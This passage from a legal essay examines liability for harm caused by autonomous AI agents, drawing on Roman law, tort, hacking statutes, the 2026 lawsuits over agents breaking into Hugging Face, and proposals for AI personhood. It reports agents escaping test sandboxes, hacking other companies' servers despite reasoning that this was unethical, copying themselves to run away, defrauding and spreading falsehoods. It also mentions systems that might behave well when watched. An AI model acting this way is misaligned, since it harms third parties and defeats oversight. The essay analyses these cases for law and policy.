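| Less dangerous | Pomeranian: an Air Canada chatbot that offered a discount the airline did not want to honour | Fox: an agent that spread false rumours about a programmer who had rejected its code |
| More dangerous | Pit bull: military AI | Wolf: an agent that empties a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet |

There are also strays, agents that somebody started and forgot about. Weinstock expects true wolves to appear when thousands of agents give orders to one another and nobody can trace an act back to a person. A bank's website might refuse entry to an agent without the equivalent of a dog collar, and a shop's website might let such an agent browse but not buy.

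This is a sensible way to sort risks but a less reliable guide to liability. Weinstock says that if a wolf bites you, there is no one to sue. That is true of a wolf born in the forest, but if the wolf escaped from a private zoo last week, the victim may well be able to sue the zoo. Every AI agent either started in someone's keeping or descends from one that did, so calling an agent a wolf may mean only that the victim cannot find whoever could be sued.

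Pet owners and breeders probably released Florida's first wild Burmese pythons, and the snakes did so well in the Everglades that raccoon and opossum numbers there have fallen by 99%. *Python Hunting* (Stone and Stone, 2025) compares the snakes with AI that keeps running after its owner loses control of it. A lawsuit is little use in either case, because the victim may not know whom to sue, and the damage may be far more than the defendant could pay. Florida therefore pays people to hunt the snakes.

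Stone and Stone want the money for recapturing a machine to be collected before it escapes. Owners of risky machines would register and tag them and pay a fee, which would be higher for machines that are harder to catch. An owner who disposed of a machine properly could get the fee back, and if the machine escaped, whoever caught it would collect the fee as a bounty. A regulator could also require owners to prove that they still controlled their machines, for instance by giving a machine an instruction to carry out within a fixed time. Florida did none of this with pythons. It did not require owners to tag or sterilise the snakes, and it had no fund for removing them.

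Stone and Stone propose defining a machine as abandoned once its last registered owner can no longer show control over it, even if the owner wants it back. A second-degree escape would therefore count as abandonment. The machine's owner would then lose the deposit, whereas the Roman owner was freed from the claim after losing the bear.

Their proposals are for robots and other machines that act on the physical world, and would be harder to apply to software. A program can make a copy of itself that lacks the tag. A hunter in the Everglades can kill a python on public land, but someone hunting a program may have to get into a stranger's computer. Stone and Stone also concede that Florida's effort to control the pythons seems to be failing.

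### Slaves who did harm, and slaves who fled

The Romans could not say of an enslaved person what they said of a bear. Slaves reasoned, made plans and decided whether to obey, but the law treated them as property, so a victim could not simply sue them. The victim brought what lawyers call a noxal action against the master, who could either pay for the harm or surrender the slave. Ulpian's reason for this choice was that a master who had not known about the offence should lose no more than the slave. (Much later, admiralty courts reached a similar limit by letting claimants sue a ship itself.)

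A master who knew of the offence was liable in full and could not avoid this by surrendering the slave. The jurists took "knew" to mean that he could have prevented it. Paul, another jurist, imagines a slave who does damage across a river, against his master's will, while the master watches. The master does not count as knowing, because he could not have stopped it.

The victim's position also depended on what became of the slave after the offence:

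| What happened to the slave | Whom the victim could sue |
|---|---|
| He stayed with his master | The master, who could pay or surrender him |
| He went to a new owner | The new owner |
| He gained his freedom | The freed man himself, and also a former master who could have prevented the offence |
| He ran away | Nobody while he was gone, if the master swore that he could not produce him |
| He ran away on his master's orders | The master, who could no longer choose surrender |
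| His master abandoned him | Not the master, according to the jurist Julian |

The fugitive and the freed man were both out of their master's control, but only the freed man was liable for his own wrongs. Flight ended the claims against the master, but the fugitive was still his property. According to Scott's translation, a master could sue someone who injured his fugitive slave. Medieval lawyers thought that a judge could also let the master search other people's houses for him.

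An escaped AI system, like a fugitive slave, is out of reach but has no legal standing. Under the noxal rules, the sawmill would get nothing, because the furniture maker could truthfully swear that it could not produce the copy. Those rules did hold a master liable for arranging a slave's escape, but the furniture maker was only careless.

Surrender also works badly for something that can be copied. An owner who surrendered a slave lost the slave's labour, but the furniture maker could give the sawmill a copy of its purchasing agent and keep using the original.

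Roman jurists disagreed about whether a slave who did wrong with his master's knowledge had committed an offence of his own. Celsus thought a slave who obeyed an order had not, because he would have been put to death for refusing. Ulpian preferred Julian's view that suing the master did not excuse the slave, though the victim could collect only one penalty.

### The slave's fund

Noxal actions dealt with wrongs, and contracts needed separate rules. Heine and Quintavalla (2023) explain in *Bridging the accountability gap of artificial intelligence* that from about the second century BC, many slaves ran ships and shops for their masters. Suppliers were reluctant to deal with them because they could not sue a slave, and his master did not have to honour the deal. Roman magistrates gradually introduced six remedies against the master.

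Three of the remedies made the master liable without limit when he had put the slave in command of a ship, appointed him to manage a business or ordered a particular transaction. But the master was liable only for dealings within the job he had authorised.

Under the other three remedies, the master was liable only up to a limit. The best known concerned the *peculium*, a fund that the slave managed but the master legally owned. If a deal went wrong, the supplier could claim from the master up to the value of the fund. Under another, the supplier could claim whatever profit the master had made from the deal. The last applied when a master knew that his slave was trading with the fund. If the fund could not cover the debts, the master had to share it with the other creditors instead of first taking what the slave owed him.

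The legal scholar Ugo Pagallo has proposed a digital *peculium* for AI. A firm might put £20,000 into an account for its purchasing agent, and suppliers would know they could claim no more than that. Heine and Quintavalla think the idea is promising but only part of what is needed. They favour a range of remedies for different uses of AI, developed step by step as the Roman ones were.

The fund would work best while the agent was under supervision. By November the runaway copy was short of money, so the sawmill would have found almost nothing to claim. It could not have claimed the furniture maker's profits from the deal either, because the copy kept the proceeds. The sawmill could argue that the copy was doing an authorised job, since the firm had set its agent to buy timber, but the firm could reply that it had appointed only one buyer. Heine and Quintavalla suggest that when an AI acts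 outside its assigned tasks, liability could move to its producer or programmer. On that approach, an escape might give the sawmill a better claim against the developer.

### The objection to slavery as a model

Heine and Quintavalla say that Roman law is not a blueprint for AI, because slaves were people who could think and feel, and could do far more than an AI system. This difference matters morally as well as practically, because the Roman rules depended on treating people as things. One Roman statute covered killing someone's slave and killing someone's cattle in the same clause, and the owner got the money in both cases. In noxal surrender, the owner handed over a human being to the person that human being had injured. We can reasonably object to treating these rules as a clever way to share business risk, whatever AI turns out to be like.

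Another objection to using Roman slavery as a model is that, if AI systems could be moral patients, it would risk repeating slavery's central wrong, which was to own beings whose interests count. If they could not, the comparison would still mislead by likening owning software to owning people. Lawyers also don't need the model to cap what owners can lose or to provide a fund for victims, because limited companies and insurance already do this.

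### Employers and their employees

The nearest modern equivalent is an employer's liability for harm its employees cause. If a delivery driver carelessly hits a cyclist while on the job, the driver is liable, and so is the employer, even if it chose and trained the driver well. The usual reasons for holding the employer liable are that it profits from the work, can supervise it and is better able to insure against accidents.

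An employer is generally not liable for what independent contractors do, or for what employees do purely for their own ends. An auditor with a grudge against his employer, the British supermarket chain Morrisons, put the personal details of nearly 100,000 of its staff on the internet. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that Morrisons was not liable, because he was pursuing a vendetta and not doing his job.

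By that test, the furniture maker would have trouble avoiding liability for its copy. The copy was dishonest, but it was trying to buy and sell timber, and employers are often liable when an employee does the job dishonestly. Anthropic's models also kept to their assigned tasks. The OpenAI agents that helped one another would give an employer a slightly better defence.

The comparison fails once an employee leaves. If an employee resigns and starts a business alone, the employer is no longer responsible for what they do, and anyone they cheat can sue them directly. The runaway copy was never employed, so it could not resign, and the sawmill cannot sue it.

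An employer is also normally liable only if the employee committed a legal wrong, and the law does not currently recognise AI systems as capable of committing one. The UK Human Rights Blog leaves open whether an AI agent's owner could be liable in this way. If courts began to treat such agents as employees, firms would be liable for more than they are now.

### A free act by someone else

A developer using its system's agency as a defence would do better to rely on the law of causation. Hart and his colleague Tony Honoré argued that a free, deliberate and informed act by another person normally breaks the causal chain between an earlier act and the harm. The House of Lords applied this idea in a 2007 criminal case, in which a man had prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to another man, who injected himself and died. The court held that the supplier had not caused the death, because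 an adult had freely chosen to take the drug. If the furniture maker's copy chose just as freely to cheat the sawmill, perhaps neither the firm nor the developer caused the fraud.

Being an agent in the broad sense is not enough for this defence. Dogs and toddlers pursue goals, but nobody thinks a dog's decision to bite breaks the chain of causation. In Roman law, a person who put a sword into the hands of someone insane could be liable for what followed. The insane person could not be, because the jurists thought he was no more capable of fault than an animal or a tile that falls from a roof. If the copy is an agent but not a moral agent, it is in the same position as the insane person, and whoever equipped it is still liable.

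Even a responsible person's free act does not always break the chain of causation, because some people have a duty to guard against that act. In 1962 seven boys from a borstal, an English prison for young offenders, were working on an island in Poole Harbour. They slipped away one night while their officers were allegedly in bed, took a yacht and damaged another one. The boys knew what they were doing and could be punished for it. In 1970 the House of Lords nevertheless held that the officers' employer, the Home Office, could be liable to the second yacht's owner. The boys were likely to take a boat to get off the island, so this was the kind of harm that the officers were there to prevent.

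The judges limited the Home Office's liability for what the boys did. One judge, Lord Diplock, held that it owed a duty only to owners of property near the place of detention that the boys were likely to steal or damage as they got away. If one of the boys had burgled a house in Leeds a year later, its owner would have had no claim. Distance hardly limits a runaway program, so a court would need some other limit, such as the type of harm. Liability would then probably extend to the fraud on the sawmill but not to the libel of a politician six years later.

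The law on reservoirs has a similar defence. In *Rickards v Lothian* (1913), someone blocked the basins on an upper floor and turned on the taps, and the building's owner was not liable for the flood because a stranger had caused it on purpose. An AI system that planned its own escape would be both the thing that escaped and the cause of the escape, so it would be odd if the firm that was supposed to contain it could call it a stranger.

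Calling an AI system a true agent would relieve its maker of liability only in unusual cases. The system would have to be a moral agent that acted freely, and its maker must have had no duty to guard against that kind of harm. A court would also have to accept that the system was a separate legal person rather than the maker's product or tool. Even a maker that persuaded a court of all this might face the argument that it should pay for the harm as the system's employer.

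## How present law treats harm that no human ordered

Suppose a developer in California is testing how well a new model can break into computers. The test is supposed to stay inside a sandbox, but a flaw lets the model onto the internet. It finds a leaked password, enters a dental clinic's booking system, copies the records of 4,000 patients and deletes the appointments calendar. The clinic closes for three days and loses $60,000. Nobody at the developer asked for any of this. Similarly, according to KQED, the models that attacked Hugging Face had been given the task of hacking, but nobody had told them to break into another company's servers.

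### Hacking law and the guilty mind

Most serious crimes require both an act and a guilty state of mind. Taking a stranger's umbrella, for example, is not theft if you think it is yours. For some crimes the prosecution must prove that the defendant intended the result or knew about it, while for others it need only prove recklessness, which means seeing a serious risk and taking it anyway.

In the clinic's case, the model broke in, but the law does not treat it as a person who can commit a crime. The developer's staff can commit crimes, but none of them meant the model to enter the clinic's system or knew that it had. Hacking law assumes that a human intended the break-in, as Sokhansanj (2026) points out in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*

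The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, punishes people who "intentionally" access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. Several of its other offences require that the defendant acted "knowingly". One offence requires only recklessness about the damage, but the access itself must still be intentional. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, quotes Justice Department guidance that prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. A prosecutor in the clinic's case would probably be unable to prove this.

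Former Justice Department lawyers disagreed about prosecuting the companies over the real break-ins. Kiran Raj told the Associated Press that it would be "a pretty big stretch" to say the companies had intended them, and that it would be hard to attribute an AI agent's own intentions to its company. Leonard Bailey, who used to run the department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson he would not consider a charge under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act as it stands. Michael Zweiback was more open to prosecution. He says in Tucker (2026), *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, that the department has laws it could use against a company that was "reckless in the way that it tests its AI agents". But recklessness in testing would not be enough under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

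Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who works on cybersecurity and AI, argues that only the first company could say it did not know its agents might do this. He thinks that after three or four incidents, a company that lets it happen again does so knowingly. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. But knowing that something will probably happen at some point is different from knowing that it is happening. A large restaurant chain knows that some customer will get food poisoning this year, yet it does not knowingly poison anyone. Repeated incidents are better evidence of recklessness. They would help prove knowledge if, say, an engineer saw unexplained traffic from the sandbox and let the model continue.

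The FBI's director, Kash Patel, told Congress in September that the bureau should pursue people who create such models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". That test would rule out the clinic's case. The attorney general, Todd Blanche, said the Justice Department would investigate anyone associated with AI who broke criminal law. *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that nobody had filed criminal charges over the OpenAI break-ins by 13 October.

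Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports on OpenAI, they would read like an indictment that included a confession. An American company can be guilty of a crime that an employee commits on the job if the employee was acting at least partly for the company's benefit. But the company's guilt comes from the employee's state of mind, and the law does not treat an AI agent as having one. Ohm accepted that the need to prove intent could limit the use of hacking laws, as Roll Call reported in *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

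### The AI criminal mastermind

Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, extends the problem to crimes that an AI agent commits through people. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money". The agent designs an illegal pyramid scheme and hires people through freelancing websites to set up a company, arrange its finances and organise meetings. The scheme is running within weeks, and the user, who never wanted a crime, is shocked.

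Under an old rule of criminal law, a person who uses an innocent person to commit a crime is guilty of that crime. In the sixteenth-century English case of *Saunders and Archer*, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple, she passed it to their child, and the child died. The wife was innocent because she did not know about the poison, and the husband was guilty of murder. Krook's freelancers are in the wife's position if they do not know what they are helping to build. But the AI agent is in the husband's position, and no court can convict it. The user and the developer intended nothing illegal, so Krook concludes that nobody is guilty.

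The argument works for crimes that require intention or knowledge, including most hacking offences, but some crimes require neither. If the dental clinic were an English hospital and a patient died because the records were missing, the developer could be guilty of corporate manslaughter, provided that its grossly bad management had caused the death. A conviction for the same escape could therefore depend on whether anyone died.

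When a user asks an AI to commit one crime and it commits a bigger one of the same kind, Krook also thinks the user is guilty of the bigger crime if they foresaw that it might happen. English courts took roughly that view of accomplices for about thirty years, but in 2016 the UK Supreme Court held that foresight is only evidence of intention. Foreseeing that an AI might break the law is therefore weaker grounds for guilt than Krook suggests.

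To close the gap, Krook proposes that users and the people an agent hires should be strictly liable for commonly known risks, and that developers should face strict liability offences for harm to the public. He considers punishing the AI itself impractical. Duff objects that strict liability offences condemn people who may have done nothing wrong, and his objection would also apply to the offences Krook proposes for developers.

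A bill from the US senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would keep some requirement of fault, according to a Taiwanese news report, 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. An operator would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. A developer would be liable if it failed to install reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that its agent was able to hack. In the clinic's case, the developer knew that the model might be able to hack, since the test was meant to measure that ability, so the case would depend on whether the sandbox was a reasonable safeguard.

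### Suing for negligence

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also lets some victims sue, but they have to prove the same intentional access, and they can't use the Act to sue over negligently designed software. The clinic would do better with an ordinary negligence claim. It would have to prove that the developer owed it a duty of care and breached that duty, and that the breach caused a loss the law compensates.

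Carelessness would be easy to prove if staff had seen an earlier model get out of the same sandbox and had gone on testing. It would be much harder to prove if nobody had known the sandbox was flawed, because the court would have to decide what a careful developer does in a field with few settled standards. California argues that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. OpenAI has called its models' behaviour "unexpected" and "unprecedented", which no developer could easily say about a break-in after July 2026.

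Since 1 January 2026, section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm". The developer could still dispute foreseeability, argue that something else caused the loss, or ask the court to reduce the damages because the clinic had let its password leak.

The type of loss may be the biggest obstacle. Courts are reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial losses. In 2019 the Supreme Court of California refused to let businesses near a huge gas leak sue for lost income when the leak had not damaged their property. The clinic could reply that the model damaged its property by deleting its calendar, but American courts have disagreed about whether data counts as property. The patients would have to show that the copying harmed them, which would be hard if the model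 was only looking for its flag and never used their records.

The clinic would also have to know whom to sue. Hugging Face learned who had attacked it only because OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, and a small clinic would be less likely to identify its attacker alone.

If the model had belonged to a customer, the clinic might also want to sue the customer. In *Whodunit?*, Pearson proposes shielding people who use AI from negligence claims, while leaving them liable for harm they cause intentionally or recklessly. His example is a grandparent whose blog repeats a slander that an AI made up. The shield seems fair in that case, but it is harder to justify for the furniture maker, a business that gave its agent a payment account and an administrator's password.

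### Whether an AI model is a product

American product-liability law makes sellers pay for injuries and property damage that their defective products cause. If the defect is in the design, the victim usually has to show that a safer design was feasible. Courts have traditionally limited the term "product" to physical things, so software does not clearly qualify.

Lawsuits over chatbots have begun to test how the law treats harm that no human ordered. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product-liability claim go ahead against Character Technologies after a 14-year-old user killed himself. The judge treated the company's app as a product only for claims about its design, not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The law firm Tyson & Mendes describes a similar lawsuit against OpenAI by the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine. A California court has grouped the Raine case with others as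 the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), though that name is not a ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product.

The clinic would find it easier than the parents to separate design from speech, since deleting a calendar does not express an idea. But its claim would probably fail because product liability applies to companies that sell or distribute a product, and this developer was still testing its model. Someone harmed by the same model after its release would have a better case.

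The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product, and applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. A victim does not have to prove carelessness. When technical complexity makes a defect excessively hard to prove, the court must presume one if the victim shows that it is likely.

The directive also weakens the excuse that Matthias gave the maker of his self-adjusting lift. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the product's ability to keep learning after its sale. A maker can still escape liability in most cases by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

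None of this would help the clinic much, even in Europe. Only individuals can claim under the directive, and it does not cover data used for professional purposes. The patients are individuals, but the model copied their records without destroying them. The developer could also argue that a model under test has not gone on the market or into service. The directive would be much more useful to someone who lost family photographs because of an AI assistant they bought.

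### Testing as an abnormally dangerous activity

If a construction company uses dynamite and debris goes through a neighbour's roof, the company has to pay however careful it was. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) proposes the same rule, strict liability, for advanced AI. He argues that powerful models create a risk to computer systems that nobody can fully remove, so whoever tests or uses them should bear the cost. The company hosting a model and the user might both be liable for the full amount, so a victim could collect all of it from either. Under this rule, judges would not have to study the latest research to decide what reasonable care was. Ohm also urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable.

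Under this rule, the clinic would only have to prove that the developer carried out the activity and that its loss came from the danger that makes the activity abnormal. Porcaro admits that the rule has traditionally covered physical harm, so the clinic would face the same problem as the sawmill. He thinks courts could extend the rule, especially where a cyberattack causes physical damage, and that state legislatures could write their own version.

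The incidents of 2026 are weak evidence that testing is highly dangerous even when people are careful, because OpenAI let testing continue after warning signs and Anthropic's exercises had an internet connection that should have been closed. The more carelessness a victim proves, the less anyone can infer from the accident about the risk of careful testing. The case for Porcaro's proposal would be stronger if models kept escaping from sandboxes that independent experts had checked.

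Defining the activity narrowly would also help. The rule does not apply to activities in common use, and using an AI model is now about as common as using a spreadsheet, but only a few organisations test how well a model can hack with its safeguards off.

### The lawsuits so far

Hugging Face is the most obvious plaintiff in a suit over the July attack. Its head, Clément Delangue, wants some way to hold companies accountable but said Hugging Face would not take legal action for now (Asharq Al-Awsat, *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?*, 2026). Florida sued OpenAI over ChatGPT before the attack (PPC Land, 2026). Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI over the attack itself (Lotz, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, 2026), and California followed with its own suit in November.

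| Filed in 2026 | Plaintiff | Main claims | What the plaintiff wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June | Florida | negligence, strict liability, deceptive practices, public nuisance | damages, an injunction and up to $10,000 per violation |
| 29 September | LASST | unfair competition, based partly on California's hacking law | an injunction and legal fees, but no damages |
| 16 November | California | public nuisance, unfair competition | an injunction, repayment of gains and $2,500 per violation |

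LASST first has to show that it was itself injured. It says it diverted dozens of staff hours from other work to brief regulators and the public, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). This part of the claim may succeed. In a doctors' association's 2023 case against an insurer, the Supreme Court of California accepted that diverted staff time could count as an injury.

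California's hacking law, like the federal one, requires knowledge, which is harder to prove. Section 1714.46 stops OpenAI from blaming its agents' autonomy, but it does not remove the knowledge requirement. LASST alleges that people at OpenAI caused the break-in "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". Wilful blindness generally means strongly suspecting something and deliberately avoiding finding out. OpenAI did not run its monitors on these tests, but that would count as wilful blindness only if it left them off to avoid learning what its agents were doing. OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely without merit".

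California's lawsuit mostly avoids this problem. The state argues that OpenAI's testing endangers the public and that OpenAI misled people about how safe the testing was. Neither claim requires proof that anyone at OpenAI knew its agents were inside Hugging Face, and the second is about the company's own statements. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*).

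Some officials want to hold individuals responsible as well. The Florida Attorney General is suing OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally for "reckless and willful conduct". Murphy has said that executives whose products cause damage might go to prison.

### Tool, product or employee

The Iowa Attorney General, Brenna Bird, said that OpenAI had let its "powerful tool" attack another company's network. Hawley told the Senate hearing that AI agents are "a product". Ohm compared them to employees. Each description fits a different area of law:

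- If the model is a tool, hacking law applies to anyone who deliberately used it to break in, and in the clinic's case nobody did.
- If it is a product, the company that sold it is liable for its defects.
- If it is like an employee, what it knew and intended could count against the company.

A court deciding a claim for negligence or an abnormally dangerous activity does not have to choose whether the AI is more like a tool, a dog or a trainee. Both claims depend on what the developer did, and a developer can be careless with any of the three.

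None of these routes requires the model to be a new kind of agent. *AI agents are breaking into companies on their own*, in The Next Web, suggests that courts will have to decide whether a model is "a product, a service or something new". But a court that called it something new would still have to decide which rules applied to it. The question matters even less in California, where section 1714.46 prevents a developer from using the model's autonomy as a defence, even if the model is unlike any earlier agent.

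Novelty matters most in hacking law, where the gap exists because a model can choose a victim, as a person does, but has no more legal standing than a tool. Each trait is familiar, but the combination is new, and the model has it whether or not it has escaped. Congress could close the gap without deciding what the model is, by treating an agent's knowledge as its company's in hacking cases. LASST's complaint points out that some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face showed in their reasoning that they knew the attack was unethical. A record like that from employees would be strong evidence against OpenAI under hacking law, but under current law the agents' reasoning is mainly evidence of what OpenAI could have discovered by monitoring them.

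## Systems with no owner, and proposals to make them legal persons

Every lawsuit described so far had a person or a company to sue. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes a case that may not have one. Someone builds an AI system that finds its own funding and pays for its own servers. The owner dies, the system keeps running for years, and then it harms someone.

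Suppose a retired engineer sets up an agent that controls the heating in commercial greenhouses. Growers pay it a small fee, which it uses to rent a computer. The engineer dies in 2027 without telling anyone about it. In 2034 a manufacturer changes the units its thermometers report in, the agent misreads them, and a grower loses £90,000 worth of tomatoes overnight. The agent has £6,000 in its account. It has not changed since the engineer died, but as Leibo and colleagues point out, a harmless system can become dangerous when the world around it changes.

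The agent probably does have a legal owner. A dead person's property goes to their heirs, or to the state if there are none, so the engineer's daughter may own a business she has never heard of. This helps the grower little, because the daughter was not careless and nothing in the agent's records leads to her. The engineer may deserve some blame for building a system with no end date, but his family divided the estate long ago.

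The agent has not escaped, because the hosting company could delete it in a minute. If it had spread copies across a dozen countries, as the runaway trading agent did, nobody could stop it either, and that would be a third-degree escape.

A simple remedy would be to require every AI system to have a named owner or guardian. Leibo and colleagues think this would fail too often because owners die or hide behind shell companies. They expect ownerless systems to become common. There is little sign of that yet. The six agents that Masumori and colleagues put on the internet in 2026 could not earn enough to keep running.

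### Personhood as a bundle

Leibo and colleagues propose that when nobody can find a system's owner, the law should treat the system itself as the party that owes the money. That would make it a legal person, meaning something that holds legal rights or duties in its own name, though they do not think it would need all the rights and duties that people have. They model this on the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's work on property, which showed that communities often split ownership into separate rights. For example, a villager might be free to graze sheep on a meadow but have no power to sell it.

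Personhood could be split up in the same way. The greenhouse agent might have a duty to pay for damage and be able to make contracts, but have no vote and no right to keep running. A different bundle of rights and duties suits the Whanganui River in New Zealand, which became a legal person in 2017. The local Māori people regard the river as an ancestor, so the law gives people duties towards it, and nobody expects the river to pay for flood damage. Leibo and colleagues say that, whatever the bundle contains, the system must be "addressable", meaning it has a lasting name or registration that lets others find it and hold it to its duties.

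Leibo and colleagues call their approach pragmatism, after the philosophical tradition of William James. A pragmatist asks whether a supposed difference matters in practice, and drops the question if it doesn't. They imagine a woman whose will appoints as her executor an AI trained on her diaries and messages. Her family needs to know whether the AI will be faithful to her wishes and competent with money. Leibo and colleagues consider it irrelevant whether the AI consciously intends anything.

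If they are right, people can decide what to do about an ownerless system without first deciding whether it is a new kind of agent. That seems correct for the grower's £6,000, which is worth the same whatever the agent is. But some facts about a system's nature matter in practice. For example, a court that wanted to deter the agent with a fine would have to find out whether a fine could deter it. Pragmatism can therefore set aside the question of whether the system is conscious more easily than the question of what kind of agent it is.

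It is also less convincing about blame than about money. Suppose a town finds that burglaries fall whenever it jails a particular innocent man. Jailing him is useful, but he doesn't deserve it. Leibo and colleagues could say that jailing innocent people does more harm than good in the long run. That is probably true, but most of us would object even if it were false. Leibo and colleagues treat talk of morality as a way of enforcing important norms, so they would not accept that what someone deserves is a further fact. Someone who thinks it is can adopt their proposal for the courts and still ask who, if anyone, is to blame for the tomatoes.

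### Suing a ship

Their main precedent is the lawsuit against a ship. Ships can do great damage, and their owners are often abroad or hidden behind several companies. Maritime courts therefore allow an action *in rem*, "against a thing", as well as the ordinary action against a person. In outline, it works like this:

1. A ship wrecks a pier. The pier's owner files a claim that names the ship as the defendant.
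2. The court has the ship arrested, so it cannot leave port.
3. The shipowner may come to court to defend the claim, and can usually get the ship back by leaving a deposit or guarantee.
4. If nobody comes, the court can decide for the pier's owner and order a sale of the ship.
5. The pier's owner gets paid out of the proceeds, along with anyone else who has a valid claim on the ship.

In the greenhouse case, the grower would file a claim naming the agent by its registration or account number. The court would order the hosting company to suspend the agent and the bank to freeze the agent's £6,000. The engineer's daughter could come forward and defend the claim. If she didn't, the grower would get the money, and the court might sell the agent to another heating firm.

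Leibo and colleagues suggest that agents might need a registration certificate to trade, and that a court could cancel it as a further penalty. They compare this to medieval outlawry, in which a court withdrew the law's protection from an offender. Other firms would refuse to deal with an outlawed agent, partly because they could face penalties if they did.

The main difficulty is that agents can be copied. A ship is in one port at a time, but a court that arrests one copy of an agent may leave fifty others running. A sanctioned agent could also clone itself and register the clone under a new name, much as a dishonest trader closes a company that owes money and opens another. Leibo and colleagues suggest making identities impossible to transfer, recording which agent created which, and requiring deposits. They also want the companies that supply the underlying models to refuse service to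 any agent without valid credentials. That check would work on the greenhouse agent if it sent its requests to a company's model, but not on the furniture maker's copy, which took its model with it.

Selling the system to compensate its victims would also be difficult. A court can sell a ship that has wrecked a pier because the ship is safe with a better captain, but it would hesitate to sell software that had been defrauding hospitals. If it deleted the software instead, the victims could recover only the money in the accounts.

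In *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) object that actions *in rem* do not hold things responsible. Their examples include *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828) and a 1941 case against packages of "Mrs. Moffat's Shoo-Fly Powders for Drunkenness". In the wine case, the courts were deciding who could have the wine, and they named it as the defendant so that the decision would bind everyone with an interest in it, including people they could not find. On this account, suing the greenhouse agent would be an indirect way of suing the engineer's heirs.

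The objection applies better to wine than to ships. In 1868 the US Supreme Court held a steamship, the *China*, liable for a collision caused by a pilot whom New York law required it to take on board. The owners had not chosen the pilot and were not at fault, but the court treated the ship itself as the wrongdoer, though the owners still stood to lose it. English judges have moved the other way, and in 1998 the House of Lords held that the real defendants in an action against a ship are its owners.

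Maritime law provides a way to recover money from an object whose owner is missing, but this is weak evidence that an object can be responsible for anything. The grower only needs the money, and a court can already collect a debt from a dead man's bank account without making the account a person. It could collect from the agent's £6,000 in the same way.

### Finding a new owner

Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, would give an ownerless system an owner instead of making it a legal person. If anyone can trace the system to its creator, the creator would own it and whatever it earns, as the owner of a cow owns its calf. The rule would also cover systems that another AI system made without instructions. The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that nobody would own such systems, and worries that people would then renounce their AI systems and go on using them tax-free.

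If nobody can trace the creator, ownership depends on where the system is running:

- On a server that only one firm uses, the system belongs to that firm. Fagan compares it to a beaver, which in some places belongs to the owner of the land where it has built its home.
- On a large cloud service, it belongs to whoever first gets decrypted access and takes custody of it, as a wild elk belongs to whoever captures it. Amazon would not own a stray system merely because it was on Amazon's machines, since Amazon did nothing to attract it and has no special reason to look after it.

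Fagan suggests that governments or charities pay a bounty for systems that would cost more to catch than they are worth. He thinks declaring the government the owner would achieve nothing, because the government would still have to catch the system and nobody else would have a reason to try.

These rules work well for finding a useful agent a new owner. A heating firm might gladly take over the greenhouse agent for its customers, and it would then be liable for the agent's next mistake. The rules are less help to the grower who has already lost a crop. No firm would want an agent with £6,000 in the bank if it had to pay the £90,000 as well, and if the new owner didn't have to pay, the grower would get nothing from that owner.

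Fagan's rules are also hard to apply to copies. Only one hunter can capture a given elk, but two hunters could decrypt two copies of the same agent on the same day while a third copy went on trading. Paying a bounty for each copy could encourage people to make more, since copying an agent is easy. When the French authorities in Hanoi paid for rats' tails in 1902, people cut off the tails and released the rats to breed. A bounty would have to depend on proof that no copies were left, which may be impossible to provide. Fagan notes that hunters would also need an exemption from hacking law.

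Fagan rejects legal personhood because it would not make a hidden system easier to find. An AI system with a duty to pay tax could create untraceable offspring, let them do the work and secretly collect their earnings. A malicious system might disguise itself as ordinary traffic, rewrite its own code, and behave well whenever it was likely to be seen. The same problem counts against Fagan's own rules, because people can't own a system they can't catch, though a bounty at least gives them a reason to look for it.

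### Companies run by software

The usual precedent for making an AI system a legal person is the company. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) traces corporate personhood to a 1250 commentary on Church law, in which Pope Innocent IV described how a monastery could have rights as a *persona ficta*, or fictional person. He stressed that these rights differed in kind from a human being's because a monastery has no soul.

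Lawyers still make a similar distinction. According to Alexander and colleagues, the law creates fictional persons but merely recognises natural ones. A company ceases to exist when a court dissolves it, but a human being would still exist if a court struck their name from every register. List argues that companies are also agents in their own right, but courts let companies sue before philosophers had settled whether they are. Giving an AI system the kind of legal personhood that companies have would therefore not show what kind of agent it is.

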